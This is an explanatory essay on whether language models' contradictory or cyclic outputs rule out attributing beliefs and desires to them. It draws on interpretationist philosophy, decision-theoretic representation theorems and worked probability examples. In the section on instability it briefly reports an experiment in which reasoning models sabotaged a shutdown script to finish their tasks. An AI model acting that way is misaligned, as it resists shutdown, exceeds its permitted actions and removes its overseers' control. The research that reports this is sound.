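# Whether incoherent outputs from language models rule out attributing beliefs and desires to them

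## What it means to attribute beliefs and desires to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Users often say that a model thinks the meeting is on Tuesday or wants to please, just as they would say of a person. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions can be literally true. One argument against them starts from the fact that models sometimes contradict themselves.

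*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of incoherent answers. The Ajay River in India is north of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, and it answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When they asked in separate conversations whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered No in 126 of 200. The two answers cannot both be right. The model's written reasoning for the first question compared hemispheres, which settles the matter, but for the second it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

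Does the model believe that the river is north of the salt flat? It behaves as though it does when asked one way, but mostly behaves as though it doesn't when asked the other way.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" gets most of the probability. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

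The software can pick the most likely token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each token i a raw score z(i), and at temperature T the token's probability is exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Yes" 0.2, odds of four to one. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to sixteen to one, and at temperature 2 they fall to two to one. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "No" approaches 1.

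A model can give different answers to the same question because its outputs are sampled at random. Sampling can't explain all contradictions, though. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) ran every model at temperature 0, except one that has no such setting, and the models still gave conflicting answers to logically equivalent questions.

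A model's context is the text it takes into account when it computes the next token. This includes the user's messages, the model's replies so far, and any instructions the developer has put at the front. The context window is the maximum amount of text that can fit. A new conversation starts without the text of earlier ones, unless the product adds notes from them, and the network's internal settings stay the same between conversations. When Gemini received the second river question, it had no record of its answer to the first. Imel and Qi (2026) point out in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the rules of probability don't by themselves require the probabilities reported in two calls to agree.

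Contradictions within one conversation are different, because the earlier answer is still in the context. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests for them with a game of twenty questions, in which the model must choose a secret target and answer every question consistently with it.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training that shape a model's probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a large body of text, often trillions of words. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Predicting text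 indirectly pushes a model towards consistency, because much of the text is true and true statements never contradict one another. But the text also contains errors, fiction and disagreements, and next-token prediction doesn't check one answer against another.

Some critics think that a system that learned to predict words only predicts words, and so believes nothing. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It treats the task that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores the later training. The argument from incoherence doesn't depend on this inference, because it is based on how finished models behave.

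### Beliefs, desires and three kinds of incoherence

To attribute beliefs and desires to a system is to explain what it does by what it takes to be true and what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the example of a dog whose beliefs about unattended food predict what it will do. The prediction works because we are fairly sure that dogs want food, but we are much less sure what language models want, if they want anything.

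Beliefs and desires both have numerical versions. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists combine them by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the agent's credence in it and adding up the results. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the example of a model that gives an event a 60 per cent probability and then turns down a bet on it at two to one. If a one-pound stake wins two pounds, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 pounds on average, and anyone who wants the money and has a credence above one third should take it. Perhaps the model's credence isn't really 0.6, or perhaps it doesn't care about the money. It is also possible that the model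 has no credences or desires and the two outputs are unrelated.

Incoherence covers three ways in which a set of outputs can fail to fit together.

Logical inconsistency is the plainest kind of incoherence. Someone who says that a shop is open on Sundays and also that it is closed all weekend has said two things that can't both be true. Early models contradicted themselves quite crudely. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Meta's LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

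Credences can also break the rules of probability. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of a dry day, the two add up to 120 per cent, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100. Another rule is that rain and wind together can't be more likely than rain. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models against identities of this sort and found that their judgments often broke them, in systematic ways that resemble human errors.

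The third kind concerns preferences. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup has circular preferences. No utility function can represent them, because soup would need both a higher and a lower number than pasta. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) look for a less obvious version, in which a model picks A over B and an improved A over plain A, yet picks B over the improved A.

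Researchers have to define "prefers" before they can test what a language model prefers. Ajayi and her co-authors make the model choose between two options 20 times, ten times in each order, and count how often it chooses each one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead treats the token probability of an option's label as the probability of choosing that option. Under this definition, a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards whichever comes first, should give each label a probability of one half.

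### Incoherence is different from instability

A model is unstable if it gives different answers when someone rewords a question, reorders the options or asks it again. Instability can produce incoherence, but each can occur without the other.

A model's answers can be incoherent without varying. Gu and Chen describe a model that answers Yes when asked whether cats are mammals, but No when asked whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. It could give these same two answers every time. In the river example, there was some incoherence and some variation. The model almost always answered No to the first question, and it answered No to the second about 63 per cent of the time. If answers to the two questions were paired at random, about 62 per cent of the pairs would be No and No.

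A model can also be unstable while its answers, taken on average, obey the rules. Imel and Qi have a neat illustration. Suppose a model reports either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, both for a claim and for its negation. Each report averages 0.5, so the averages add up to one as they should. Yet a single pair of reports may add up to 0.4 or to 1.6, and on average the sum misses by 0.3. Whether such a model counts as incoherent depends on whether one takes its credence to be the single report or the average. (Instability was not the main problem in the three small models that they tested. Swapping a claim for its complement produced a discrepancy two to ten times larger than the change from a paraphrase.)

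A model's answers may also vary for reasons other than confusion. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point to two in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. One is ambiguity. In an earlier experiment, reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish the problems they were working on, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared when other researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority over the task. The other is indifference. Models forced to choose which nation's citizens to save will name a nation, but when researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

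Researchers use these terms differently. Graham and colleagues use "incoherence" for incompatible answers to the same question asked repeatedly, and they count two answers as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. On the definitions above, this is a severe form of instability. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) finds several narrow definitions of consistency in use, some of which conflict. Its own terms include negational consistency, which requires that a claim be true exactly when its negation is false. Violations of this are incoherence as defined above. The survey also uses semantic consistency, which requires the same answer to questions that mean the same, and violations of it are instability.

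### The argument from incoherence

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. A system has beliefs and desires only if its outputs have a certain degree of coherence.
2. The outputs of language models lack that degree of coherence.
3. So language models do not have beliefs and desires.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. Whether they are true depends largely on how much coherence counts as "a certain degree". If premise 1 required perfect coherence, it would imply that humans have no beliefs either. Smolin and Wilder observe that every kind of contradiction people have found in models also turns up in humans. If premise 1 required very little coherence, premise 2 would be false of most models. Premise 2 also seems more plausible if all of a model's conversations count as the outputs of one believer than if each conversation is considered separately.

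The argument as stated is that incoherence *rules out* beliefs and desires. A weaker version, easily confused with it, is that incoherence is *evidence against* them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system has beliefs, given that it contradicts itself, equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of such contradictions if it has beliefs and divided by their probability if it has none. For example, if someone starts at even odds and thinks that such contradictions would appear in 40 per cent of systems with beliefs and 80 per cent of systems without, her odds fall to one to two, and her credence falls from a half to a third. The contradictions would rule out beliefs only if the first figure were zero. People have beliefs and still contradict themselves, so the defender of premise 1 has to say how much contradiction, and of what kind, no believer could show.

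The strength of the evidence is also uncertain. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how a system does on a task, and competence, its underlying ability. Performance is evidence of competence but doesn't prove or rule it out, since a system can succeed without the ability or fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a person who stumbles over a double negative about cats can still be sure that cats are mammals. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a fully consistent set of probabilities.

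Sometimes a contradiction leaves us unable to say *which* belief a system has, but this doesn't show that it has none. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises this problem for models that only produce text. When a person says two incompatible things, we can watch what she does to judge which one she believes, but it isn't obvious what evidence should decide this for a model that takes no actions.

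### Why the answer matters

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give three reasons to care whether models have beliefs and desires. The first is that people make sense of one another mainly by attributing beliefs and desires, and as they deal with models more often, it is worth knowing whether models really have them or whether such talk is at best an elaborate metaphor. If attributing a belief to a model explains what it does in one conversation but not in the next, and no one can say why, the attribution explains little.

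The second reason is moral status. On one influential view, harming someone means frustrating their desires, so people might be able to wrong a system that has desires. Goldstein and Levinstein add that more may be necessary, such as consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of theories of belief and desire, language agents can have both. These agents are programs that combine a language model with memory and planning. Even if that conclusion is right, incoherence is still a problem, because preferences that run in a circle don't settle which outcome would be best for the system.

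The third is safety, because much of the worry about powerful AI is that systems may pursue goals that conflict with human ones, which assumes that they will have goals and some view of how to reach them. Worries about deception also involve beliefs, since whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. But a lack of coherent goals could be a problem too. Ajayi and her co-authors argue that it is hard to trust an agent whose choice in one situation doesn't help you predict its choice in a similar one, even if each choice looks reasonable on its own.

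How much incoherence threatens the attribution of beliefs and desires to a language model depends on what beliefs and desires are, and two theories dominate the discussion. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Representationalism is the view that beliefs and desires are internal representations with the right causal roles, so a system's internal workings matter as well as its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the attribution, and that it arises on both views. They expect representationalists to settle the question more easily, because researchers can inspect a model's internals in full.

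## Why interpretationists require coherent behaviour

Interpretationists think that what a system believes and wants depends on how well beliefs and desires explain its behaviour. When a woman fills a kettle and looks for a teabag, her actions make sense together because we can explain them by saying that she wants tea and thinks there is some in the cupboard. We can't explain the movements of a leaf blowing across a road in this way. If this is what separates things with beliefs and desires from things without them, then a system whose behaviour is too incoherent has neither.

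The best-known versions of this idea come from the philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Dennett, and rationality plays a slightly different role in each.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a translator. Suppose the speaker, Kurt, accepts the sentence "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby. The sentence might mean that it is raining, and Kurt can see that it is. Or it might mean that it is snowing, and Kurt mistakes rain for snow every time. The sentences a speaker accepts depend on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can't work out either without assuming something about the other.

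Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter should assume that Kurt's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true, which makes "it is raining" the better translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Davidson thought that interpreters have no choice about charity. He concluded that if no reading of a creature's words and actions makes its beliefs mostly consistent and true, there is no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. He didn't put a figure on "mostly". The philosopher Piers Rawling asks which beliefs have to be true, in what proportion, and whether anyone could quantify this.

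An interpreter can attribute a contradiction to someone only if there is some coherence in that person's behaviour. Davidson later described how an interpreter could identify the word for "not both" in a stranger's language by observing which of two sentences she would rather have true. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021), the interpreter could then work out her other logical words from that one. But if her choices followed no pattern, the interpreter would have no reason to translate any of her words as "not", and so no reason to think that she had contradicted herself.

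Someone who denies that language models have beliefs can avoid this difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a program without beliefs could produce output that inherits its meaning from the human text the program was trained on, much as a photocopy inherits the meaning of the original. If so, a model's "Yes" and "No" can contradict each other even if nobody believes either.

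Davidson's argument also has a gap. An interpreter may have to assume that someone is coherent to find out what they believe, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have beliefs without being coherent. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* similarly objects that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that his claims about interpretation don't support.

### Lewis on what makes Karl a believer

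Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, avoids this gap by imagining someone who already knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. He asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, rather than how anyone could discover this in practice. He answers that beliefs and desires are whatever fits our everyday theory of persons, a collection of platitudes about how people form beliefs from evidence and act on them to get what they want. This theory requires coherence because the platitudes describe people who are, on the whole, rational.

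Lewis turns the platitudes into six principles, two of which matter most here. One is his version of charity, on which Karl should have roughly the beliefs we would have formed with his evidence and training, including the mistakes. The other, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory, so that whatever Karl does at a given time should have the highest expected utility of anything he could do then. He adds that this works only if Karl's beliefs and desires are coherent enough for expected utilities to be comparable.

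If an agent's credences are incoherent, what it should do can depend on an arbitrary choice of utility scale. Suppose that getting wet has a utility of −10 for Karl, carrying an umbrella has a utility of −2 whatever the weather, and staying dry without one has a utility of 0. If his credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × 0 = −6, so he should take it. If his credence in dry weather rises to 0.5, his credences add up to 1.1, but going without still comes to −6, so he should still take the umbrella. The zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, so adding 50 to every utility shouldn't change what he ought to do. But going without the umbrella then comes to 0.6 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 49, while taking it is a certain 48, so he should leave it at home. If his credences added up to 1, the shift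 would add 50 to the expected utility of each option, and he should still take the umbrella.

Lewis required only that a person's beliefs and desires fit the principles "for the most part, more or less". He thought that when no set of beliefs and desires fits them all perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and then it is indeterminate which beliefs and desires the person has. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires, who still has desires even though there may be no fact about exactly what they are. A moderately incoherent language model might be in the same position.

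In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that many critics overlook how lenient Lewis's theory is about rationality. He distinguishes ideal rationality, which people would like to achieve but usually don't, from near-enough rationality, which makes someone more rational than irrational overall but leaves room for error. Lewis's theory requires only the near-enough kind. In a 1994 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says it "wouldn't do" to conclude that anyone with beliefs and desires must be an ideally rational economic agent. Lewis also said in a letter that everyday psychology predicts "a certain modicum of rationality".

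Lewis also allowed for exceptions. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In a working calculator of this model, a certain hardware state stores a certain number. A faulty one can be in the same state even though the state doesn't do its usual job there, and Lewis thinks that the faulty one has the number stored too. In the same way, Karl can have a desire for fame that doesn't affect his behaviour as it should, as long as the same state does so in most people. But such cases have to be rare. If the relevant kind for a language model is all the conversations it has, a few muddled ones wouldn't disqualify it, but it would be in trouble if most of them were muddled. (Lewis isn't a pure interpretationist, because he thought that beliefs are internal states with causal roles. Behaviour is still a large part of what those roles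 consist in.)

### Stalnaker and Dennett

Stalnaker (1984), quoted by Goldstein and Levinstein, defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true.

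On these definitions, a single action shows very little about what someone believes and wants. A man who opens an umbrella may think that it is raining and want to stay dry, but he may also think that it is sunny and want shade. If he then closes it when the rain stops and leaves it at home on sunny days, the second explanation looks much less plausible. A series of actions narrows the possibilities when the actions all serve the same desires given the same beliefs.

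On Stalnaker's definitions, incoherence could also undermine beliefs and desires altogether. If someone's beliefs contradict one another, they can't all be true, so it is unclear which actions would get her what she wants if they were. If her preferences run in a circle, then whatever she gets, she prefers something else in the circle. Taken literally, the definitions face the first problem even if there is only one contradiction among all her beliefs. But someone who has contradictory beliefs about set theory can still want lunch, which is a good reason to apply the definitions only to the beliefs that bear on a given action.

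Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. You could in principle predict a chess program's moves by tracing the currents in its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the position, and then look for the best move. The attributed belief and desire yield a prediction only if you also assume that the program will do what makes sense given them, so the method fails if it usually doesn't.

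Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) explains how such an attribution can be correct even though it doesn't fit perfectly. He argued that data contain a real pattern if they can be described in less space than a list of every item would take, even if the description has to include a list of exceptions. For example, a thousand yes-or-no answers take a thousand bits to list if Yes and No are equally common and in no order. If a set of beliefs correctly predicts 90 per cent of the answers, recording where the predictions fail takes about 470 bits. At 60 per cent, it takes about 970. The description also has to include the beliefs themselves, which would easily take more than the 30 bits saved at 60 per cent but might take far fewer than the 530 saved at 90 per cent. On this test, incoherent answers weaken the case for beliefs gradually, as the exceptions accumulate.

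### Representation theorems

Decision theory makes the connection between coherence and attribution exact. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains that a representation theorem has the form "behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective rationalises it", where the objective may be a set of credences, a utility function or both. The "if" part is unsurprising, since rational agents should obey the axioms of rationality. The "only if" part is more powerful because it means that any system that obeys the axioms behaves exactly as though it had credences or utilities of the relevant kind.

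Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe how both Lewis and Davidson were impressed by a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. If someone's preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, an interpreter can derive credences and utilities from those preferences. This is very attractive to an interpretationist, because if having beliefs and desires just *is* being representable in this way, the interpreter's attributions can't be mistaken.

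Bruno de Finetti proved the simplest such theorem, which is about credences alone. In Andrews's version, a system gives each event E in a finite list a number p(E) between 0 and 1, its price for a bet that pays 1 if E happens. A bettor chooses a stake b for each event and receives b × (1 − p(E)) if the event happens and −b × p(E) if it doesn't. The system takes the other side. Stakes can be negative, in which case the system buys the bet and the bettor sells it. A Dutch book is a set of stakes that makes the system lose money whatever happens. The theorem is that no Dutch book is possible if and only if some probability measure agrees with all the system's prices.

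Suppose, for example, that a system pays 0.60 for a bet worth 1 if p is true, and 0.50 for a bet worth 1 if p is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the system spends 1.10, gets back 1, and loses 0.10 whether or not p is true. If it instead sold the bets for 0.40 and 0.50, someone could buy both for 0.90 and collect 1 from the system. The system can rule out both kinds of guaranteed loss only if its prices add up to 1.

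If prices are coherent, meaning they match a probability measure, every bet has an average gain of zero by that measure, and so does any combination of bets. No combination can therefore lose money in every possible case. The harder half of the theorem is that a Dutch book always exists when no probability measure fits the prices. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit the bettor can guarantee per unit staked. In the example this is 0.05, because two stakes of 1 bring in 0.10.

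The counterpart to the Dutch book for preferences is called a money pump. Suppose the diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup will pay 10p to swap any dish for one she prefers. If she starts with salad, she will pay 10p to swap it for soup, another 10p to swap the soup for pasta, and another 10p to swap the pasta for salad. She then has the dish she started with and is 30p poorer, and the waiter can repeat the trades.

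No utility function fits her preferences, because soup would need both a higher and a lower number than pasta. This would still be true if she saw what the waiter was doing and refused the last swap to avoid being exploited, as long as her preferences between the pairs stayed the same.

Purchases can also reveal cyclic preferences, even when nobody asks the buyer to compare pairs of options. Suppose that apples cost £1 and pears £2 on Monday, and a shopper spends £5 on one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends £5 on two apples and one pear. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for £4 and had £1 left. No utility function on which more fruit is always better fits both choices. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some such utility function if and only if it contains no cycles of this kind, a theorem Andrews also discusses.

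Someone can have coherent credences about rain and coherent preferences among outcomes, but ignore the credences when choosing. Andrews therefore includes a third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, which gives the conditions under which one set of credences and one utility function for money fit a series of investments, assuming that the investor doesn't seek out risk. For example, an investor shouldn't buy more of an asset that pays out if it rains, and less of one that pays out if it is dry, just when the rain asset has become relatively more expensive. This theorem is the closest of the three to what Stalnaker's definitions require, because it tests beliefs and desires through the actions they jointly explain.

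The Dutch book example shows that no single set of credences matches both prices, and the money pump example shows that no single utility function matches all three preferences. The losses themselves don't matter for attribution. A language model that writes "60 per cent" and "50 per cent" hasn't bought anything. Losing money is also bad only for someone who wants money, and plenty of gamblers who have beliefs and desires lose it all the time.

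### Other theories of choice

Expected utility theory isn't the only theory of choice, and people often violate it. Perhaps a system with cyclic preferences has beliefs and desires that a more realistic theory would capture.

The best-known alternative is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses more weight than gains, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. A simple gamble is worth the sum of w(p) × v(x) over its outcomes, where w(p) is the weight for probability p and v(x) is the value of outcome x. This explains many choices that expected utility can't. But if the reference point stays fixed, the formula still gives each option a single number and predicts that people choose the option with the higher one, so, like expected utility, it can't accommodate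 the diner's circular preferences.

The same is true of some of the weaker theories that Andrews recommends for people who find expected utility too strict. One of them represents an agent's uncertainty by a range of probabilities and values each bet by the worst one in the range. If the range for p runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent will pay up to 0.40 for a bet on p and up to 0.40 for a bet against it. These buying prices add up to less than 1, but that can be reasonable, because the agent won't sell either bet for less than 0.60 and so isn't exposed to a Dutch book. But the agent would never pay 1.10 for the pair, and its preferences never form a cycle, because each option still gets a single value.

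Some theories of choice allow cyclic preferences. In their original paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky included a stage at which people discard obviously inferior options before evaluating the rest, and noted that this can produce circular choices. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, can also produce them. Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely to be drawn. Ticket A pays £1, £2 or £3 respectively, ticket B pays £2, £3 or £1, and ticket C pays £3, £1 or £2. A pays £1 less than B on two of the numbers and £2 more on the third. If a difference of £2 matters more than twice as much as a difference of £1, someone who wants to avoid regret will choose A over B and, for the same reason, B over C and C over A.

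Regret theory still doesn't explain the diner's choices. Her dishes are certain, so no chance event could make one choice turn out well and the other badly, and the theory predicts that she will choose whichever dish has the higher utility. Treating soup when the alternative is salad and soup when the alternative is pasta as different outcomes with different utilities would fit any choices she made, so it would predict nothing. A theory that allows cycles supports attributing desires only if it also predicts which cycles will occur.

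### Two versions of the premise

The premise that beliefs and desires require coherence has a strict version and an explanatory one. On the strict version, a system that violates any of the axioms has no beliefs or desires. On the explanatory version, a system lacks them when something else explains its behaviour better than beliefs and desires do.

According to the argument for the strict version, a model with incoherent outputs cannot be exactly represented, and therefore has no beliefs or desires. Representation theorems justify only the first step. The second depends on the philosophical claim that having beliefs and desires is the same as being exactly representable, which no theorem proves.

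The claim looks too demanding, since it would deny beliefs to anyone who had ever been inconsistent. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise this as one part of a trilemma for interpretationists who rely on existing decision theories. They argue that the procedure either fails to settle which interpretation is correct, doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or uses information the interpreter couldn't have. Elliott thinks critics of Lewis often misunderstand the role of representation theorems in his theory. Even if Elliott is right, the trilemma is a serious problem for the strict version, which needs the axioms to hold exactly.

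Exact representability is also too easy to achieve. A program that always picks whichever of two options comes first in the alphabet has transitive preferences. It picks pasta over salad and salad over soup, and the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent its choices exactly. But the alphabetical rule explains all its choices, including those between dishes it has never encountered, so we don't need to suppose that it wants pasta.

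A near fit can be better evidence of desires than an exact fit. If a system chooses once between each pair of three options, some ranking will always fit at least two of the three choices, so a utility function that fits only two is no evidence of desires. But suppose a system chooses once between each pair of ten options, making 45 choices, and the only irregularity is a cycle among three neighbours in the ranking. Some utility function then fits 44 of the 45. If the system had tossed a coin for each choice, the chance that some ranking would fit at least this well would be less than five in a million. The strict version treats this system the same as one that tosses coins, because no utility function fits all of its choices. The system does lack a single precise utility function that governs all 45 choices, but it may still have many ordinary preferences.

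The explanatory version handles these cases better. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation of behaviour predicts accurately, applies in a wide range of circumstances, and makes predictions that are easy to work out. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground does badly, because we can't independently tell when the apple has this desire. Explaining why someone bought a coffee by her desire for coffee does well. It predicts, for instance, that she won't want another after several cups. Physics would in principle be more accurate, but nobody could work out from it when a friend will want coffee.

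Lederman and Mahowald imagine a language model that someone has told about Lu, a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model might say that she teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The hypothesis that it believes Lu is a professor easily predicts these answers. The hypothesis can help even when the model makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the hypothesis would at some point become too inaccurate or too weak to explain them. If the model answered every question about everything this inconsistently, Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists should conclude that it has no beliefs at all.

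How well a belief explains a system's answers has to be judged against other explanations. In the river example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the hypothesis that Gemini believes the river to be north of the salt flat predicts No to one question and Yes to the other. It is right about 198 of the first 200 answers and at most 74 of the second 200, or at most 68 per cent overall. The cruder hypothesis that Gemini just answers No to this sort of question is right about 324 of the 400, or 81 per cent. The cruder hypothesis fits these answers better, but to find out whether it is the better explanation, one would have to try other questions, such as whether the river is *north* of the salt flat, where only the belief hypothesis predicts a Yes.

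Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a more general rival explanation. The behaviour of an agent built on a language model reflects its initial training, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests, with no clear order of priority among them. They argue that the interpretationist case is weaker if the agent's apparent goals are better described as a patchwork of competing tendencies than as a coherent set of desires. But this description is no more useful than attributing to an apple a desire to fall, unless we can use it to predict which tendency will prevail in a new situation.

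The most accurate rival to explaining a model's behaviour by beliefs and desires would be a complete account of how its training and internal workings produce each word. Lederman and Mahowald point out that such an account would be very hard to use, just as it would be hard to use neuroscience to predict what a friend will order. They don't expect better knowledge of the internal workings to change this. So the account could explain particular contradictions, as biology explains slips of the tongue, while beliefs and desires could still best explain most of what the model does.

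## How choosing words by probability can yield contradictions and cycles

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it picks one. Some incoherence seems to follow from this procedure alone. If the procedure always produced incoherence, the second premise of the argument from incoherence would be true of every language model, and nobody would need to measure anything. Three small calculations help to test this idea. Their probabilities are invented, so they illustrate what can happen but don't measure any model.

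### Contradictory answers from consistent probabilities

Suppose that exactly one of three suspects committed a burglary, and that a model's credences are 0.40 for Ada, 0.35 for Ben and 0.25 for Cy, which add up to 1, as they should. Someone asks in separate conversations whether each suspect did it, and the model gives the likelier answer each time. It answers No for Ada (probability 0.60), Ben (0.65) and Cy (0.75). When asked whether one of the three did it, it answers Yes (probability 1). These four answers can't all be true. If someone asks who did it, the model will name Ada, even though it answered No when asked whether she did it.

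Sampling would make the contradiction less frequent. If the software draws each answer at random according to these probabilities, the chance that the answers identify exactly one culprit is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.45. The answers would therefore be contradictory 55 per cent of the time, rather than every time, as they are when the software always picks the more likely answer.

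This is a small version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961 and discussed in *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013). Suppose you accept any claim that is at least 99 per cent likely. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, you should accept of each ticket that it will lose. But you also accept that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a bigger lottery.

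Kyburg also works out how many claims such a contradiction needs. Claims can contradict one another only if their separate chances of being false add up to at least 1, because the chance that at least one is false is never more than that sum. If each claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being false, a contradiction takes at least 100 claims. The denials about the three suspects have chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being false, which add up to exactly 1, so three denials are just enough.

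It follows that two claims can't contradict each other if both are more likely than not. Yet many of the contradictions researchers have found in models involve only two answers. For example, the model that Gu and Chen describe said that cats are mammals but denied it when the question contained a double negation. The two questions mean the same thing, so consistent probabilities would have made the same answer more likely for both. The lottery paradox can't explain this mistake. If the model gave its more likely answer each time, its probabilities were themselves inconsistent.

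Kyburg didn't think contradictions of the lottery kind were a disaster. He distinguished accepting a single self-contradictory statement, such as that it is both raining and not raining, from accepting many statements that can't all be true together. Accepting whatever is probable enough leads only to the second kind of contradiction, and he thought most people's beliefs already contain it. A scientist can be confident that each of a thousand measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations, and just as confident that at least one of them isn't. It would be strange to conclude that she has no beliefs about her measurements. So if a model's contradictions were all of this kind, they would be weak evidence against its having beliefs.

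### Cycles from consistent orderings

Preferences can form a cycle in a similar way. Suppose that a model compares three restaurants, A, B and C, by price, food or distance, and is equally likely to use any of these standards. The rankings are ABC by price, BCA by food and CAB by distance. A ranks above B on price and distance, B above C on price and food, and C above A on food and distance, so the model makes each of these choices with probability 2/3. If it always gives its most likely answer, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although none of the three rankings contains a cycle.

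The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, if a third of the voters hold each of these rankings, two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Majority preferences can therefore be cyclic even if every voter is consistent.

If the software samples each answer independently, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. It has the reverse preferences, B to A, C to B and A to C, with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. The total probability of a cycle is therefore 9/27, or one in three. A model that picked one standard and used it for all three comparisons would never produce a cycle.

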